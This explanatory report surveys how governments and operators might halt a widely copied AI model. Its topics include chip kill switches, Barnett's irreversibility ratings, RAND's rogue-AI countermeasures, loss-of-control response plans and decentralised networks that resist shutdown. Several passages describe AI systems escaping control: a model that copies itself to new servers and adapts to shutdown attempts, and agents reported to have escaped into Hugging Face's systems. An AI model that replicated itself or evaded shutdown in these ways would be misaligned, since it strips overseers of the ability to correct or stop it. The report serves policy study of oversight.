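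An owner can also try to remove the switch. Petrie makes this harder by putting many security blocks on each chip. Even 10,000 would take up only about 0.5 percent of a chip like the H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them. Petrie designed this mainly to resist a secret private project with perhaps a billion dollars to spend, and he treats a state that openly works on chips in its possession as a harder case.

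Ansari compares this with two other designs. One puts all control into a single "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case, which is easier to protect but means an attacker has to defeat only one component. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, saw the main advantage of such a processor in international agreements, where it could back up claims about what a chip has done or will do. The other design reuses the counters that chips already have. It is the cheapest and, in Ansari's view, the weakest, because engineers built those counters to find faults, not to resist the chip's owner.

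Ansari thinks it may be enough for tampering to leave marks that inspectors can find, as in the monitoring of nuclear material, even if the chip can be broken into. Inspectors then need to know where the chips are and have a right to visit them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, reach a similar conclusion from a plan to pause large training runs. They combine offline licensing with a global register of chips and controls on exports and production, and they expect the whole system to collapse if any of these parts is missing.

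### Who holds the keys

Someone who stole enough private keys could issue licences indefinitely, and the signers could no longer stop the chips. Someone who destroyed the keys could disable the chips for good. Petrie's remedies include keeping backups in several countries, requiring several signers, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Separate keys limit the damage from a theft, but they also let the signers stop some batches and not others, which Buterin's plan was meant to rule out.

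A government could also take control of the switch by pressuring a signer. Under the three-of-three rule, a government that controlled one signer could threaten to halt most of the world's AI. With universal signatures, carrying out the threat would also shut down its own data centres, so it would have some reason to hold back. With separate licences for each chip, it could switch off a rival's chips and keep its own running. Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that gives one party this kind of leverage. Several proposals would divide the authority among countries, but nobody has worked one out in detail.

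China's internet regulator is unlikely to welcome an official switch controlled by the United States, because it already suspects a hidden one. In 2025, after the United States lifted its restrictions on exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, the regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. Nvidia denied that it did.

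Nvidia went further in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post by its chief security officer. It argued that a kill switch in hardware is a permanent flaw that would help hackers and hostile states, because one weakness could shut down everything. It compared the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, and noted that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar rely on its processors. It also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found basic flaws in the chip, and the government's access damaged public trust.

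Part of this argument is against secret controls, but an operating licence need not be secret. The owner would know about it when buying the chip and would request each renewal. CNAS says such licences require neither hidden monitoring nor insecure backdoors. A later CNAS primer (2024) cites Apple's Secure Enclave as a hardware control that protects the customer. This security module in Apple's phones and laptops blocks unauthorised software and helps deter theft.

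Openness does not remove the single point of failure, though. Having several signers makes it less likely that one bad decision or one stolen key will cause a disaster, but a design flaw would still be present in every chip. Petrie would use several independent designs of security block, so that the others still lock out an attacker who defeats one. This also increases the danger that worries Nvidia, because a fault in any of the designs could stop a chip with a valid licence. Petrie acknowledges that such faults could block legitimate use and would rely on the testing methods chip makers already use for other components.

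Sources also disagree about privacy. The LessWrong post *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, by an adviser to the US government on chip export controls, argues that no known technique can block only the most dangerous uses of AI chips and still protect the privacy and freedom of nearly everyone else. Astral Codex Ten replies that inspecting chip factories and data centres would be much like inspecting the factories that make controlled medicines, which most people never notice. Both could be right, because a soft pause stops all users and so needs little information about them. A regulator that wanted to stop only one model would have to know which chips were running it, which would raise the privacy problem the adviser describes.

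### What exists in December 2026

Much of the underlying technology is already on sale. Nvidia fuses keys into the H100 during manufacture, and the chip can prove to an outsider which firmware it is running. Intel On Demand uses licences to unlock processor features after purchase. But in April 2026 Ansari classed hardware off-switches as still needing research, meaning that they are plausible but have no working prototype. He rated joint signing by several parties as speculative.

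No US law requires a switch in AI chips. The closest bill is the Chip Security Act, which would help the government find chips that smugglers have taken to China. When legislators introduced it in May 2025, it left room for later measures that might include remote kill switches, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 is about the chips' location. Its main requirement, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), is that within a year of enactment, exported chips must have a security mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. Periodic visits by auditors could count as such a mechanism. The requirement does not cover chips that stay in the United States.

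Even tracking has been controversial. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but its staff privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since said it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own location technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. Congress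 has not yet passed the defence bill.

Tracking the location of AI chips could be a step towards a switch. Ansari describes a proposal for "region locking", in which a chip stops working if its owner cannot prove where it is. The Chip Security Act would not require region locking, and a chip that reports its location every day can still run any model its owner loads.

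## The case that a widely copied system cannot be recalled

Shutdown duties would miss most small hosts of a copied model, and an off switch built into new chips would miss the machines already in use. Some researchers conclude that nobody can count on stopping a dangerous model once it has spread, so governments should keep companies from releasing it or, better still, from training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this argument.

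Barnett is concerned with models he calls "catastrophically dangerous". These include models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help someone develop such a model, for instance by automating AI research, and models that someone could modify to do either. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can retrain it, so the model could pass its safety tests on the day of release and still be catastrophically dangerous.

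### Training is easier to stop than running

Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, but only a few are needed to run it afterwards. If one copy needs eight, the 100,000 GPUs that trained the model are enough for 12,500 operators to run a copy each. Inspectors can look for a forbidden training run in a small number of very large data centres, but to find a forbidden copy they would have to check every cluster of eight GPUs.

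Barnett's plan therefore focuses on training. States would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that makes smaller runs more capable, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using today's models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous. If someone did train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would also have to monitor small clusters and find out what each was running, which he thinks might be prohibitively difficult.

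### Nobody can prove that every copy is gone

Suppose a company trains such a model and its government orders the company to delete it. Developers usually run many instances of the weights on different hardware during training, and they save checkpoints, so many copies exist before anyone outside the company has used the model. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

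Even if the company deletes every copy, it cannot prove that it has done so. Security features in its chips cannot rule out a copy on a disk in another building. Tamper-proof logs of the training run could not rule one out either, because somebody might have extracted the weights from the hardware without leaving an entry, which would be much easier for the developer than for an outside thief. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

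The problem is worst between rivals. If the United States and China both agreed to delete a dangerous model, neither could be sure that the other hadn't kept a copy, which would give each a reason to keep one too. The agreement could break down even if both had been honest.

Proof of deletion matters less when operators gain nothing by secretly keeping a copy. An office has no reason to hide a copy of a model that destroys the office's records, so the developer of the faulty office model could take most operators at their word. Stopping a model also does not require deleting it. Anthropic kept the weights of Fable 5 throughout the June suspension.

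### What Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse

Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI. He rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible. Three of the five concern dangerous models themselves:

- a developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model, even if nobody releases it;
- the weights of such a model become public or leak;
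- someone releases a model that can obtain computing power and copy itself to new servers without human help.

A system of the last kind might also adapt to attempts to shut it down, which would make stopping it extraordinarily difficult.

The other two concern knowledge. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, and they may discover new approaches or get dangerous abilities from existing models by running them for longer on each problem. Nobody can withdraw a method once it is widely known. The computing needed for a given ability falls by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 GPUs to train today would take about 410 in five years at the lower rate, or about 28 in two years at the higher rate. A ban on large training runs would then not cover that model unless governments kept lowering the threshold.

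These ratings are Barnett's judgements, supported by reasons but not measurements. He admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. But the same uncertainty makes it easy to ban something harmless. He answers that the first steps, such as tracking chips and requiring developers to report what their models can do, impose relatively little burden and do not halt anything. The ban itself would be much more burdensome because it would need intrusive inspections between rival powers. He thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept these today, although the United States and the Soviet Union accepted such inspections of their nuclear sites.

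### RAND's last-resort measures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines what the United States could do if an AI outside human control were spreading around the world and likely to cause an imminent catastrophe. Vermeer considered only measures with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. Three qualified: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown, and AI tools that attack the rogue system.

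The United States would create the pulse by detonating nuclear warheads at high altitude. At its peak, the electric field would reach 50,000 volts per metre and induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could permanently damage small components. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field to a tenth of its strength, so the pulse might spare the computers in large data centres, which would be the main targets. One detonation would produce a field above 75 percent of the peak over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The detonations would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, but the length of the gaps is unknown.

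A shutdown of the internet could target the routes between networks, the domain name system, or the physical connections. Vermeer thinks the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, may be the most feasible target because only 12 organisations operate its root servers, nine headquartered in the United States and the others in allied countries. Even so, most lookups would keep working for about a day from stored records. The physical network has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the rest would take other routes.

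The AI tools are speculative. "Digital vermin" would spread between computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and remove the rogue AI. The table gives each measure's main assumptions and the problem that would remain if the measure worked.

| Measure | What would have to be true | Problem left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | The pulse damages enough equipment despite shielding; enough weapons are available; it harms the AI more than people's ability to respond; other nuclear powers do not retaliate | Widespread damage to power, communications and computing |
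| Withdrawing internet routes | The US government controls nearly all the main network providers at once; they can act quickly; the AI cannot make do with smaller networks | The AI is still on the machines, and people must remove it without the internet |
| Shutting down domain names | The government controls all 12 root operators at once; stored records are not enough; the AI depends on domain names | The same |
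| Disconnecting exchanges and cables | Nearly all countries agree, and thousands of people disconnect equipment at hundreds of sites | Traffic slows but probably does not stop |
| Digital vermin | They can enter the same machines as the AI and adapt quickly enough to compete with it | People may have to remove the vermin too |
| Hunter/killer AI | It is strong enough to defeat the rogue AI, yet people can still control it | A second powerful AI that people might lose control of |

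Vermeer concluded that existing technical tools may not work against an AI that has spread worldwide, that coordination and planning before a crisis could make better options available, and that preventing the crisis is imperative if there is no effective remedy. He thought AI tools were somewhat more likely to work than the other measures, partly because their users could run them on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computing power it could find.

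Some of this pessimism comes from how Vermeer chose which measures to consider. He excluded cutting power to particular data centres, isolating parts of a network, and anything that needs long negotiations with other governments. He says such measures are probably critical parts of an overall strategy, and that authorities who knew where the AI was would do better to cut the power there than to use a pulse.

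His scenario also differs from the ordinary case of a copied model. The thousand hosts described earlier are businesses that run the model by choice. An internet shutdown would cut them off from remote customers, but each would still have a working copy on its own machines. Governments could more sensibly warn them, get court orders against them or pay them to stop.

### Planning a response anyway

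Vermeer and other researchers have worked on plans for losing control of an AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, found that companies' published safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers rehearse their procedures and prepare fast, flexible containment measures, and that governments consider making incident reports compulsory. California's 2025 transparency law counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should report, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a response plan from the safety organisation Apollo Research.

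RAND also tested how officials might react. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises with a total of 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US government officials. The participants played the president's senior security advisers. They first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

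The participants' choices depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks, and they could not easily do both. Some "no-regret" steps made sense either way, including isolating possibly compromised data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. In all four exercises, participants also wanted to shut down selected systems, but doubted that the government knew which ones to choose or had the means to stop them. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second stage. They asked for a detailed plan, backup systems and a private channel to China, all ready before a crisis. Although the participants were experienced, the exercises do not show whether any of these measures would work.

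*AI companies plot “the day after”* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a republished Axios report, describes private exercises at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies about the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. The companies' plans focus mainly on educating members of Congress, so they may do little to help anyone stop a system.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible, and argues that the costly cases deserve a response plan. It divides the response into containment, which takes away the system's capacity to operate freely, and neutralisation, which removes the threat before anyone lifts the containment. Containment is a lower standard than recall because the system may survive it, and the measures can start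 to help before anyone has found every copy.

For accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading when share prices plunge. They stop the system, let people investigate, and reset quickly. If the system is working against its operators, officials would escalate in steps and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. The mildest measures affect at most one data centre, the next level closes computing clusters or parts of a network, and the most severe shuts off power and production over a wide area. Officials should move up a level only when the incident causes roughly as much damage as the measure would.

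Gruetzemacher would also prepare society for these measures. Power stations could keep physical shutdown controls that nobody can bypass through a computer, and governments could protect food supplies against a long network failure. Officials might then be more willing to order a shutdown when needed. But he doesn't cover how to detect an incident or how countries would cooperate, and he accepts that no country could manage a widely distributed system alone. He also warns that closing data centres may fail if the system has spread to consumer devices.

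Two incidents in July 2026 showed how much stopping an AI system depends on detection. The UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test on 28 July, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. The institute found no resulting real-world harm. OpenAI's escaped agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In both cases one organisation ran the agents and could stop them, but nobody could stop every copy of a system run by a thousand independent hosts.

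### What a partial halt is worth

Partial halts may still be useful even if a perfect recall fails. Barnett says that if someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, governments should at least monitor the developer's computers, and that if only a limited group has the weights, authorities might be able to stop them from spreading further.

The value of a partial halt depends on how much harm one remaining copy can do. If 950 of the thousand hosts stop running the faulty office model, and the other 50 serve no more customers than before, the model will destroy about 95 percent fewer records, which makes the partial halt well worth doing.

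The calculation changes if a single copy could cause a catastrophe. If each running copy independently has a 0.1 percent chance of causing one in a given month, the chance of at least one catastrophe that month is about 63 percent with 1,000 copies and about 5 percent with 50. The partial halt therefore removes most of the immediate risk and gives people time to prepare. But if each copy has a 10 percent chance, the overall chance with 50 copies is still more than 99 percent. Barnett's argument is strongest for models this dangerous, where even one overlooked copy is a serious threat.

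These figures probably overstate the benefit of a partial halt. The hosts that refuse to stop are likely to be the least careful, and customers of the 950 that stop may move to them. A halt also helps only if people use the time well, for instance by repairing the software that the model can attack. The forum post *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that if defenders could reliably block an AI's attempts to do harm, even open-source models would no longer threaten human survival. Nobody has shown that complete protection is possible, but partial protection would lower the danger from each remaining copy and so make a partial halt more useful.

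A developer deciding whether to publish weights should still assume the decision is permanent, because neither a response plan nor better defences would bring the copies back. For models already public, any halt depends largely on how many operators choose to stop.

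## The case for leaving the decision to the operators

Some people would accept that operators decide whether a widely run model stops, and would design AI systems accordingly. They worry more about who would control an off switch than about not having one. In June 2026, a single letter from the US government led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from users worldwide the same day. A government with worse motives could use the same power against its critics, or to keep the best models for itself.

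*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) sets out this argument in detail. Long works at Pluralis Research, which develops the technology he describes, so he has an interest in the conclusion. He expects companies to stop publishing the weights of leading models because they cannot recover training costs of hundreds of millions of dollars or more if they give the weights away.

 

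If Long is right, a handful of corporations and states will control the most capable AI. Hu and Rong (2026) write in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that companies that cannot match the leaders' computing budgets publish weights to attract developers, which is a reason to doubt his forecast. But the public still depends on those companies continuing to publish.

Long's alternative is protocol learning, in which many parties pool their machines, train a model together and share its ownership. He thinks the network has to pay the contributors. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked in March 2020 at less than a hundredth of the computing power of the AI chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. Bitcoin pays its operators, and in 2022 they used an average of about 17 gigawatts, about 70 times what Meta's chips would draw. Payment can attract hardware, but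 AI training needs different calculations from Bitcoin's, so a protocol learning network would have to attract different machines.

### How protocol learning works

Long leaves many technical details open, but the scheme has five main steps:

1. The network splits the model into stages, each a block of consecutive layers, and gives every stage to several machines, as other swarms do.
2. During training, results pass from stage to stage, corrections travel back the other way, and each machine adjusts its own weights.
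3. The network checks the work, because participants could otherwise collect payment for made-up results.
4. Contributors receive credentials in proportion to the computing they supplied. A credential gives its holder the right to use the finished model, and the holder can transfer that right to someone else.
5. When a credential holder sends a request, the machines answer it together. Nobody can run the model outside the network, because nobody has all the weights.

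Ideally, each machine would send a short mathematical proof that it had done the calculation correctly. Long found no effective way to produce such proofs for leading models. One obstacle is that computers round numbers differently, so two machines that both do the calculation correctly can get slightly different results from the same data.

The alternative is to require a deposit that participants lose if they are caught cheating. Suppose each piece of work pays $2, the deposit is $100, and the network recalculates one piece in ten. Someone who fakes a piece of work gains $2 but loses $10 on average, so cheating is unprofitable. The drawback is that participants have to lock up money as well as supply computing.

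### Weights that nobody can copy

Splitting a model does not by itself keep the weights secret, because a thief could leave and rejoin the network under new names until they had collected every stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the weights on both sides of each boundary between stages, for example every 30 seconds, without changing the model's output.

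For example, in a model with two weights, stage A multiplies its input by 4 and stage B multiplies the result by 5, so the model multiplies by 20. The network picks a random number, say 2, then multiplies A's weight by it and divides B's by it. The weights are now 8 and 2.5, which still multiply to 20. At the next change the random number is 5, and the weights become 40 and 0.5. A thief who copied A after the first change and B after the second has 8 and 0.5, which multiply to 4 instead of 20. Real models need large random grids of numbers instead of single numbers, and the machines discard each grid after use.

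The protection depends on what share of the machines the thief controls. In a network with 20 stages and ten copies of each, a thief with 0.1 percent of the machines would probably collect every stage after a few hundred rounds of leaving and rejoining if the weights didn't change. With changing weights, the thief has to collect all 20 stages within about three rounds. By Long and colleagues' formula, the chance of doing this even once in a million rounds is less than one in 10²⁴. But if the thief controls about 3 percent of the machines, the formula no longer rules out the theft. Keeping more copies of each stage lowers that threshold and makes the network harder to halt.

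A thief could instead retrain mismatched stages until they worked together. When Long and colleagues tried this on a model with about a billion weights, it took at least 60 percent of the computing needed to train the model from scratch. That much computing would stop a small group, but perhaps not a large company or a state. It also falls short of Long's 2024 definition, under which extracting a model should cost more than training a new one. The tests simulated a network on a single machine, so they provide little evidence about attacks on a real one.

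### What secrecy does to a halt

Unextractable weights would prevent the problem of the thousand small hosts, because no host could take a private copy. They could also make a successful halt harder to reverse. If every machine holding a particular stage of the model erased it, nobody could run the model from the parts left on the other machines. Parts saved at different times would not fit together, but operators who had all saved their parts at the same moment could still restart the model.

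Until then, the shared system keeps running as long as the machines online cover every stage, and outsiders cannot extract the weights. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their design prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights and could help someone host harmful AI "without fear of takedown". They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour and publish the results.

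This weakens one of Long's arguments from 2024. He expected everyone to know the model's design, its training data and any later changes, and thought this would remove the risk of hidden dangerous behaviour. Publishing this information would make it harder to plant such behaviour, but would not necessarily reveal a fault that nobody intended. The developer of the faulty office model could have published all its training data without anyone noticing that the model would delete records.

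### The no-off problem

Long calls the difficulty of stopping such a model the "no-off problem" and considers it the most significant long-term risk of protocol learning. A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but stopping a swarm would require all the participants to withdraw their machines within a short time. A model that could influence people might meanwhile persuade others to join, even if it were not conscious and had no goals of its own.

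Profit makes agreement harder. Suppose a thousand operators split $1 million a month equally, so each receives $1,000. If 500 leave for safety reasons and customers keep paying the same total, the remaining 500 receive $2,000 each. Each departure then makes staying more profitable and gives newcomers more reason to join. Customers might stop paying if they became afraid of the model, which would weaken this incentive, but they may still find a dangerous model very useful.

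Long describes an emergency measure for networks that rely on deposits. Outsiders could join a training run and deliberately submit bad work until they ruined the model. With the deposits in the earlier example, a million bad pieces of work would cost them about $10 million. A government could easily afford that, but so could a hostile state or a competitor that wanted to ruin a harmless model. The measure also works only during training, and it would fail if the network found a nearly perfect way to check work using little computation. Long thinks the only option left then might be physical, such as disrupting communications.

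### Why Long still expects less risk

Long concludes that protocol learning would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI. Companies now have reasons to rush because they fear a competitor will get ahead. If a pooled network could train better models than any of them, he argues, they would gain more by joining it. Smaller countries could contribute computing and own part of a leading model, instead of depending on one that another country controls. Nobody could quietly retrain the model to remove its safeguards, because changes would have to go through the network's shared governance.

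Each of these benefits has a limit. Ownership follows computing power, so a company or state with enormous data centres could gain a large share, and Long accepts that they would have more influence. The need for wide consent would also slow repairs. Long does not estimate how much any benefit reduces risk or how much the no-off problem adds, so his conclusion depends on which danger seems worse. People have good reason to agree with him if they mainly fear that a government or company will abuse its control over AI, but not if they fear the kind of model Barnett describes, where a single running copy could cause a catastrophe.

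Most of the benefits are also possible with an off switch. A network could publish its training data, share its ownership widely and still let a quorum of operators stop the model.

### Putting the rules in the protocol

Hu and Rong would build such limits into the protocol, the technical rules that every machine in the network follows. They argue that ordinary laws need someone to obey them. With decentralised AI, there may be no identifiable person in charge, which they call the accountability gap, or the person in charge may be unable to stop the system, which they call the incapacitation gap.

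Their example of the incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison, but the program kept running. Sanctions did sharply reduce its use, because intermediaries complied with them.

A protocol can instead make a forbidden action fail. Hu and Rong point to a draft Ethereum standard under which a program holds the payment for an AI agent's job until an evaluator approves the work. Similarly, a swarm's software could stop serving a model unless a quorum of operators reapproved it every week. Designers would have to include the rule from the start, and operators could still remove it if enough of them switched to altered software.

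The people who write the protocol would have a great deal of power, so Hu and Rong set four conditions:

- Legitimacy: the designers need authority from some accepted process, as building codes get theirs from elected governments.
- Contestability: people must be able to challenge and change the rules, for instance through upgrades or expiry dates.
- Transparency: the designers must explain the rules and their trade-offs in readable language, because publishing the code is not enough.
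- Non-domination: no designer, rich token holder or powerful operator may have arbitrary power over the others.

They accept that no existing proposal meets all four, and that agents could move to networks with weaker rules.

### Who controls Bittensor

Bittensor is a running network that promises shared control. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded it in 2019, and its cryptocurrency, TAO, had a market value of $2.7 billion in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The network is a payment system for many AI projects, not a single shared model. More than 100 teams run these projects, called subnets, according to Bittensor Commons (2026), a non-profit that promotes the network. In each subnet, some operators do the work and others grade it.

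Far fewer people control the blockchain itself. Bittensor's developer roadmap (2026) describes a Triumvirate of three developers appointed by the Opentensor Foundation. Any two of them can change the network's code. In 2025, Bittensor described a Senate that also had to approve proposals, to protect against stolen keys. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, developers have since removed the Senate, and there is no voting on the blockchain. The table compares the 2026 arrangement with the published plans.

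| Decision | Who could make it in 2026 | Who would make it under the plans |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the code or the reward formula | Two of the three Triumvirate members | The same two, subject to review by up to 32 large stakeholders and project owners |
| Pausing the blockchain | The Opentensor Foundation, which controls block production and halted the chain in a 2024 emergency | Elected validators would produce the blocks |
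| Moving rewards between projects | Traders, whose purchases and sales affect the formula; graders, who can destroy a project's rewards | The same, plus a vote to switch off rewards for projects that abuse the system |

Under Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), reviewers would have between one and two days to respond after two Triumvirate members approve a proposal. With all 32 seats filled, 24 votes in favour would put the change into effect almost immediately, and 17 against would cancel it. If too few reviewers voted, the change would go ahead. The developers had not introduced this system by August 2026, and Bittensor's list of upgrades, *Releases*, does not include it among those up to October.

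### The Covenant dispute

On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor, where it had run some of the most prominent subnets and used one to train a large language model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor's shared governance "decentralization theatre" and said that Steeves effectively controlled the Triumvirate. Dare also accused Steeves of suspending rewards to Covenant's subnets, removing its power to moderate its channels, retiring its infrastructure and selling tokens to put pressure on the company. TAO lost 15 percent of its value within two hours.

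Steeves replied the next day that he could not suspend rewards, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets. He said he did so because the subnets were not running, and that the sale changed their rewards as anyone's sale would. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts, but did not respond to the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate. Even if his account is right, a large holder could reduce a project's rewards without anyone else's consent, which is hard to reconcile with Hu and Rong's condition of non-domination.

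After Covenant left, other operators began reviving all three of its subnets from open-source code, according to a report on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. If a developer left because its model was dangerous, other operators might revive the model in the same way.

The dispute also led to new rules. On the night Covenant left, Steeves announced that ownership of a subnet would depend on how long its team committed to lock its tokens. An upgrade in July based ownership on "conviction", a measure tied to locked tokens. The network had no on-chain voting at the time.

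Steeves has since conceded part of Dare's point. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation* describes an essay in which he admits that Bittensor is not decentralised the way Bitcoin is. He argues that decentralising too early locks in mediocrity, and notes that Bitcoin's creator kept control for its first two and a half years.

While the Foundation keeps its control, it can stop the blockchain and with it the payments to every subnet. But the operators' machines would stay on, and anyone with a full copy of a model could keep running it without being paid. If the Foundation hands block production to elected validators, as it plans to, many more people will have to agree even to stop the payments.

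## Whether all operators still depend on something that can be cut off

Operators can run a model without Bittensor's payments, so stopping the payments would not stop the model. An outsider could stop it by cutting off something else only if every operator needs that thing, only a few parties supply it, and operators cannot replace it quickly. How often operators need it also matters, since a host needs electricity constantly but needs a download site only when it fetches the weights.

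### Large computing clusters

Storing a model takes much less hardware than serving it to many users. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2025, has a trillion weights, according to The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek*. At 8 bits (one byte) per weight, a model that size takes up 1 terabyte (TB). A server with eight 192-gigabyte (GB) GPUs has 1,536 GB of memory, enough to hold the model and leave 536 GB for the conversations in progress. At 16 bits per weight, the model would take up 2 TB and need a second server. At 4 bits, it would fit on three of the eight GPUs.

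The leading open-weight model of late 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is bigger. Moonshot released its weights in early November, and it ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' tasks. It has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 TB at 16 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The 4-bit version would just fit on the same eight-GPU server, with 136 GB to spare. The model uses only about 104 billion weights for each piece of text, but the server has to keep the others ready because the next piece may need different ones. Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*, estimated that running the previous version, which is the same size, at a practical speed would take 12 to 16 Nvidia H200 processors and cost 100 to 200 million yen, very roughly a million dollars.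 Many companies and research institutes can afford that, though few individuals can.

Serving millions of people takes far more hardware. Suppose one server can handle 200 conversations at once, and a service with 10 million daily users has 500,000 of them online at its busiest moment. The service needs 2,500 servers, or 20,000 GPUs at eight per server. If governments closed 99 percent of the servers, the other 25 could handle 5,000 conversations at a time. The model would still run, but nearly all of its users would lose access.

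Demand for K3 surged so much within 48 hours of its launch in July that Moonshot itself ran short of computing power and suspended new subscriptions, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. Barnett adds that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Blocking a model from running in those centres would therefore end its mass use, even if anyone could still download it, provided that the host countries cooperated.

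Cutting the number of conversations from 500,000 to 5,000 would prevent about 99 percent of the damage from the faulty office model. But a criminal group using a model to break into companies' computers might need no more than 5,000.

### Cloud accounts

Many hosts rent their servers, and a cloud company can stop them by closing their accounts. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record which processors each customer uses, for how long, and with how much power and bandwidth, for billing and fraud detection. In one set of tests, software used such signals to tell AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested this method on customers who disguise their work. To halt a particular model, a cloud company would also have to know which customers were running it, which is harder to tell from outside.

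Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approaches a legal threshold. A threshold meant to catch large training runs would miss a small host. A host that runs eight GPUs for 30 days uses 5,760 chip-hours, while a developer that trains a model on 100,000 GPUs uses that many in about three and a half minutes.

A cloud company can stop a host at once by closing its account, but the host can start again as soon as it has copied the weights to another company. Customers can also split their work among several companies or countries. A cloud company has no control over machines that operators own.

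Cloud companies might hesitate as well. In July, 50 companies, including Google and OpenAI, supported a letter against sweeping restrictions on downloadable models, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Amazon and Anthropic did not sign. A company that opposes general restrictions may still agree to close the account of a host with a dangerous model. But a government seeking a quick halt would have to convince several cloud companies at once, some of them outside its jurisdiction.

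### Download sites

The 4-bit version of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes about three hours to download at 1 gigabit per second, so many operators could have their own copies before a hosting site removed the files.

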